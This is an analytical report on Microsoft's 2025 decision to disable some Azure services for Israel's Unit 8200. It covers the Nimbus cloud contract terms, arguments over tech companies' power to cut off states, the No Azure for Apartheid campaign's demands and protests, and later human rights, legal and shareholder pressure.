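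Amazon and Google already supplied cloud services to the Israeli state under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they won in 2021. According to Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender*, Microsoft lost that tender, which covered ministries, other public authorities and the military. The winners agreed to build data centres in Israel, which reduced the exposure of government data to foreign regulation.

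Google and Amazon also reportedly accepted terms that would make a similar cutoff very difficult. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 Magazine investigation, draws on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of the contract. Under the contract, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if it violates their normal terms of service, and they face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. According to a ministry analysis, Israel can use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

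Another clause reportedly applies when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell the customer. The company must then send Israel a payment whose amount identifies the country by its telephone dialling code. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). If the company concludes it cannot reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels.

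Google said any suggestion that it had evaded its legal obligations was false, and Amazon said it had no process for circumventing confidentiality orders. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code. Israel's Finance Ministry denied requiring companies to break the law, but confirmed that both had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

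There is evidence beyond the leak for the restriction on withdrawing services. Data Center Dynamics' *Israel government says AWS and Google can't boycott Nimbus project* reported in 2021 that the Nimbus contract prevented AWS and Google from halting services to the government, in whole or in part. Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, said officials had considered the possibility of a halt when they wrote the tender.

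It is less clear whether these protections would cover Unit 8200's archive if it is now with Amazon. Ynet described the military's cloud as separate from Nimbus, but Israeli security sources told +972 Magazine that the army had made extensive use of infrastructure built through Nimbus. If the archive is under a different contract, Amazon's freedom to remove it would depend on terms that are not public.

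### The argument over a company's power to cut off a state

Berger, a legal scholar writing in Lawfare, sees the September decision as a useful check on surveillance. Berger builds on the idea of technology companies as "surveillance intermediaries", which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein developed in 2018. Apple acted as one when it refused to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. Microsoft, by contrast, supplied the infrastructure that made the surveillance possible, so it could withdraw that infrastructure.

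Berger doubts that anyone else would provide this check. After the failure to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more information, and courts in many democracies defer to governments on national security. But Berger also points out that Microsoft acted without clear public rules. If it objects to a surveillance programme itself, and not only to the use of Azure for it, it is unclear whether it should also worry about an agency using Excel or Windows. A company might also stop a lawful and justified programme, or cut off an agency that needs time to move sensitive data off the company's servers.

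Israeli commentators have focused on the second danger. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* warns that the same power could reach command systems, airport facial recognition and the apps that deliver air raid alerts. Israel Hayom linked the decision to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's call for Israel to become self-sufficient in security industries. Ynet suggested that other companies might follow Microsoft, but noted that competitors could profit by replacing it.

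The institute's article argues that even Nimbus offers no real protection, since Amazon and Google could enforce their acceptable use policies from abroad. The leaked contract terms contradict that claim, but Israel still depends on the companies, because a contract can make withdrawal expensive but not physically impossible. The article proposes that Israel build its own capacity or obtain "ironclad contractual guarantees".

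Both sides may overestimate what Microsoft's decision showed. The unit had reportedly moved its data out before the cutoff and was considering another American provider, so Microsoft had limited power to stop the programme. Berger predicted that agencies might respond to such cutoffs by avoiding private companies. According to Globes, Israel's defence units instead moved work to two other private companies, which had reportedly agreed under Nimbus to give up much of their freedom to withdraw.

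Such guarantees would protect Israel from a supplier's arbitrary decision, but they would also remove the check that Berger values. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in these decisions, but warns against hasty restrictions on companies. A federal role would not satisfy the Israeli critics either, because another government would then have a say in whether Israel's military kept its cloud services.

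## How No Azure for Apartheid judged the decision and what it still demands

Hossam Nasr, an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it was not enough. Microsoft had fired Nasr in October 2024 after three years at the company. The New Arab quoted him as saying that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" and that the vast majority of its contract with the Israeli military "remains intact".

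The word "unprecedented" seems fair, since the Guardian called the decision the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. The Real News Network, a non-profit news outlet, quoted that line when it interviewed three other workers whom Microsoft had fired. One of them, Anna Hattle, hoped the decision would be "the first domino to fall", because technology companies tend to wait for one another before they act. So far, Amazon and Google have reportedly taken on more of the Israeli military's cloud work instead.

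### One unit and some services

Nasr gave his full argument the day after the announcement, in Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel’s Access to Cloud Services* (2025). He began by saying that the decision applied only to Unit 8200 and that Microsoft also sells technology directly to air, naval and ground units. Microsoft has confirmed that the decision affected only one unit, but the names of the other units come from press reports.

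The campaign uses one figure that is wrong, or at least unsupported. Julius Shan, another fired worker, told The Real News Network that more than 635 subscriptions remained. The Associated Press had counted at least 635 before the cutoff, including some of Unit 8200's own.

Nasr also said that even Unit 8200 had lost only some storage and some AI services. Smith's wording supports this. Hattle added that because Microsoft had not said which services it disabled, outsiders could not be sure the unit had stopped using Microsoft's technology for the same purpose. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would prevent the military from shifting the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other subscriptions, and the company would not answer, according to The New Arab. There is no public evidence that the military did this, and the unit had reportedly moved its recordings elsewhere by then. But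 another unit with an Azure account could in principle load the same files.

Smith and Nasr broadly agree that Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli military, but they disagree about whether that business is acceptable. In August 2025 Smith said that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's work for the military protected Israel's cybersecurity, and his September memo exempted that work. Outsiders can't check the "vast majority" claim because the contracts are not public.

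Nasr said Unit 8200 might be the "most intrusive" unit that Microsoft works with, but was "probably not the most deadly". He cited reports that Microsoft supplies an air force unit involved in strikes on Gaza, as well as units that handle Gaza's population registry and West Bank settlements. Microsoft has not confirmed these reports. Nasr's ranking of the units by deadliness is hard to defend, because an intelligence unit may help choose a target that an air force unit then bombs, in which case both contribute to the same death. But his case doesn't depend on the ranking, because cutting off Unit 8200 doesn't stop any other unit from using Azure to select or strike targets.

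Nasr compared Microsoft to a knife seller who learns that a customer is killing children and then stops selling one type of knife to one of the customer's limbs. In this comparison, the Israeli military is a single agent whose guilt is already established, so any partial cutoff seems absurd. Microsoft treats the military as a large customer with many accounts and enforces its terms against particular uses, so in its view a partial cutoff is normal enforcement.

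Nisreen Jaradat, who lost her job the same week as Hattle and Shan, judged the decision by its effects in Gaza. "A starving Palestinian child cannot eat a disabled Azure service," she told The Real News Network.

### The four demands

No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, an online petition addressed to the company, contains four core demands:

1. Stop supplying Azure to Israel's military and government, and end any related partnerships.
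2. Publish every link to the Israeli state, armed forces and technology industry, arms makers included, and commission an open, independent audit of those links.
3. Publicly call for an immediate and permanent ceasefire, as more than 1,000 employees had asked in an earlier petition.
4. Protect Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and their allies, along with pro-Palestinian speech, actions and fundraising on company platforms.

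Shan said after the cutoff that Microsoft had met none of the group's demands. That is correct if partial progress does not count. The September decision moved Microsoft slightly towards ending the contracts, and the Covington review produced a little disclosure, though about one allegation and without a published report. The decision did not address the demands about a ceasefire or employees' speech. Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire two weeks later, which made that demand somewhat less urgent, although Tech Justice Law says that more than 1,400 Palestinians have been killed since then.

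The group also wants Microsoft to rehire Nasr and Abdo Mohamed and apologise to them. Microsoft fired both on 24 October 2024, hours after they held a lunchtime vigil and fundraiser at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. According to the petition, an online group that publishes activists' personal details posted about one of the firings almost two hours before the worker heard of it. The campaign wants Microsoft to investigate its human resources department over the apparent leak.

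Microsoft's position is hard to reconcile with the campaign's main demand. The company describes its dealings with Israel's defence ministry as a standard commercial relationship, which implies that the ministry may keep buying as long as it follows the terms. The campaign objects to the sales even if the ministry complies. Shan said there was no "moral, legal, or ethical way" to do business with an entity that is committing genocide. The demand also extends well beyond the military, because "government" would include civilian ministries that have no role in surveillance or targeting. The petition cites Microsoft's 1986 withdrawal from apartheid South Africa as a precedent.

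The campaign accuses Israel of genocide and apartheid, and Israel denies both. Amnesty International (2025) uses both terms and notes that a United Nations commission of inquiry has concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. Human Rights Watch accuses Israeli authorities of crimes against humanity, including extermination and apartheid, and of "acts of genocide". In January 2024, the International Court of Justice found that the rights South Africa had asked it to protect were plausible and ordered interim measures, but it did not decide whether Israel had committed genocide. The petition overstates this ruling when it says the court found that Israel was plausibly committing genocide.

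### Did protest cause the decision?

Nasr told Democracy Now! there was "no doubt" that the cutoff and both of Microsoft's 2025 reviews were "a direct result of our organizing". The Guardian wrote that the decision resulted directly from its own investigation. Smith thanked the newspaper in his memo and did not credit the protesters.

| Date | Protest or press report | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
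| January and February 2025 | +972 Magazine and the Associated Press report on the Israeli military's use of Azure, and employees complain | Opened its first review |
| 15 May 2025 | Workers send executives a petition against the contracts | Published the result, "no evidence" of harm |
| 19 May 2025 | Joe Lopez, an engineer, interrupts Nadella's speech at the Build conference | Fired Lopez |
| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian investigation appears | Opened the Covington review on 15 August |
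| 19 and 20 August 2025 | Protesters set up an encampment at headquarters | Called the police, who arrested protesters on the second day |
| About a week later | Protesters hold a sit-in in Smith's office | Smith held a press conference within hours, and the company fired four workers that month |
| 25 September 2025 | No single event | Announced the cutoff |

Nasr and Hattle said the workers' petition had at least 2,100 signatures, equal to a little under 1 percent of Microsoft's roughly 228,000 employees. In spring 2025, Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted Mustafa Suleyman, then the company's head of AI, at an anniversary event, and Microsoft fired her several days later. Lopez followed in May, and Fortune (2025) reported that he also emailed colleagues to dispute the company's account of how Israel used Azure. Police arrested Nasr twice in August, once at the encampment and once in Smith's office.

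The encampment and the sit-in cannot explain why Microsoft opened the Covington review, because the review came first. Nasr says Microsoft announced the review to head off protests it expected, just as it had published the May findings days before Build. That may be right, but it makes his claim very hard to refute, because anything Microsoft does before or after a protest can be read as a reaction to it. The campaign also protests all year, so most dates are close to a protest. Microsoft's June 2026 summary, for instance, appeared the day after another round of demonstrations at Build.

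Jaradat thinks the protests were the main reason for Microsoft's decision. She told The Real News Network that journalists had already described the military's heavy use of Azure in January 2025 and its use of Azure for intercepted calls in February, but Microsoft did not withdraw any services. In her view, the August article added only the scale of the surveillance and Nadella's name, and the larger change was that the protests had escalated.

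Jaradat understates what was new in the article. It identified an archive, the country where it was stored and the unit it belonged to, details Microsoft could check against its own billing and usage records. Covington's question came directly from the article, and the evidence Smith cited included Azure storage in the Netherlands. But Jaradat is right that reporting alone had not been enough before. The detailed article and the biggest protests came in the same month, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the decision.

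Microsoft, the campaign and The Guardian each have an interest in their own version of events. Hattle said Microsoft wanted to hide the influence of protest because admitting it would encourage more. The campaign needs supporters to believe that protest works. Maximillian Alvarez, who interviewed the workers, said The Guardian had a "vested interest" in stressing its own reporting. There is some evidence from inside the company that managers took the protests seriously. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza". But Microsoft could have worried about the protests without changing its contracts because of them.

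Most plausibly, the journalists supplied the evidence of a violation, and the workers made it harder for Microsoft to announce a second time that it had found nothing. AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by a Quaker organisation that supports Palestinian rights, also describes pressure from employees and others as the background and the press revelations as the trigger. The two causes overlap, because the Guardian investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources from the company. Some people who worked there therefore contributed to the decision whether or not they ever joined a protest.

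### Protests since the cutoff

On 9 October 2025, as the ceasefire in Gaza was taking effect, protesters returned to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. They called the cutoff an "insufficient" half-measure and handed out flyers repeating their demands, according to Arab News' *Protesters persist in demanding Microsoft cut all ties to Israel* (2025). They now also supported Amazon workers who opposed moving the surveillance data to Amazon's cloud. In November, Patrick Fort disrupted the keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference and resigned.

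Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026, but the campaign did not treat his departure as a concession. It accused him of overseeing the development of Azure tools for the Israeli military, but told The National that it would not let Microsoft "scapegoat one or a handful of individuals". This matches its view of the cutoff, since neither removing a manager nor disabling a subscription ends the contracts. Microsoft's public relations firm said the company would add nothing to its original announcement.

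Microsoft's Build conference moved from Seattle to San Francisco in 2026, and the campaign followed. On 2 June protesters rallied outside the venue while a hired plane circled for two hours with a banner reading "MSFT powers genocide". The next morning they chanted from kayaks. The Canary's *NO Azure for Apartheid* (2026), a sympathetic account, says that Microsoft security guards shoved Fort and then told police that the protesters had started it, and that police detained him briefly.

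In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers again called on Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli military. Nasr told KIRO 7 that the cutoff was "validation that direct action works" (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). Microsoft replied that it had concluded its investigation.

### What human rights and legal groups ask for

Like No Azure for Apartheid, human rights organisations welcomed the decision but found it too narrow. Human Rights Watch and its five partners asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any product or service that contributes to abuses, and end the relationship in such cases. Amnesty International asked it to investigate its contracts and its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel, and to ensure that none of them is connected with violations of Palestinians'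 rights. Microsoft could meet either set of demands and keep an email contract with a civilian ministry if its review found no link to abuse, whereas No Azure for Apartheid wants such a contract ended regardless.

For military contracts, the gap may be small. If the two organisations are right about the scale of Israel's crimes, few services to the units involved would pass their tests. A review of this kind is more difficult because it requires Microsoft to know what its customers are doing, and Microsoft does not open their files. A complete break avoids this difficulty because nobody has to prove how a particular service was used, but it would also cut off harmless uses, possibly including defences against cyberattacks on hospitals or power stations.

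The legal groups that wrote to Microsoft on 7 December 2026 took a position closer to the campaign's. Besides an independent investigation, they demanded that the company stop providing anything "potentially contributing" to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law. The word "potentially" makes this a much lower threshold for stopping services than the one Human Rights Watch proposed. They also asked Microsoft to publish its full findings on Unit 8200. Several of the groups had sent a first warning a year earlier, and they said Microsoft's response showed "an unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency". Such letters may matter later even if Microsoft ignores them, because formal notice makes it harder for a company to tell a court that it did not know of the risk.

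### The shareholder votes

At Microsoft's annual meeting on 5 December 2025, investors made a milder request, proposing that the company report on how well its human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud products. The proposal failed, with 26.34 percent of votes in favour (Microsoft, 2025). GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had supported it, which is rare for a first-time proposal. Microsoft's board and Glass Lewis, a rival adviser, opposed it.

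The vote looks more like general unease about human rights than support for a break with Israel. Nobody had asked shareholders to approve such a break. The proposal requested a report that would have covered customers everywhere, and a separate proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries won slightly more support, 27.48 percent. Both sides still tied the vote to Israel. Ekō, which backed the proposal, said the result showed growing concern about Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) and its affiliated investment adviser JLens said the proposal aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and welcomed its defeat.

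A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders filed the proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. Together they held more than $300 million in shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers, but this was still a tiny stake in Microsoft. In the proposal, published by the Seattle peace and justice centre IPJC (2026), the shareholders argue that The Guardian found the misuse that Microsoft's own checks had missed. They also cite American immigration authorities' use of Microsoft's cloud.

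Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) praises the June summary as "a rare example of transparency" but objects that it dealt with only one case. In its October filing, the organisation connects the investors' concern with the campaign's demand for protected speech, arguing that employees had been raising these risks since 2024 and that firing protesters may deter others from reporting abuses. Microsoft says its policy against retaliation covers the reporting channel it opened in November 2025. That may reassure employees who report confidentially, but it does not meet the campaign's demand that workers be free to protest openly at the company.
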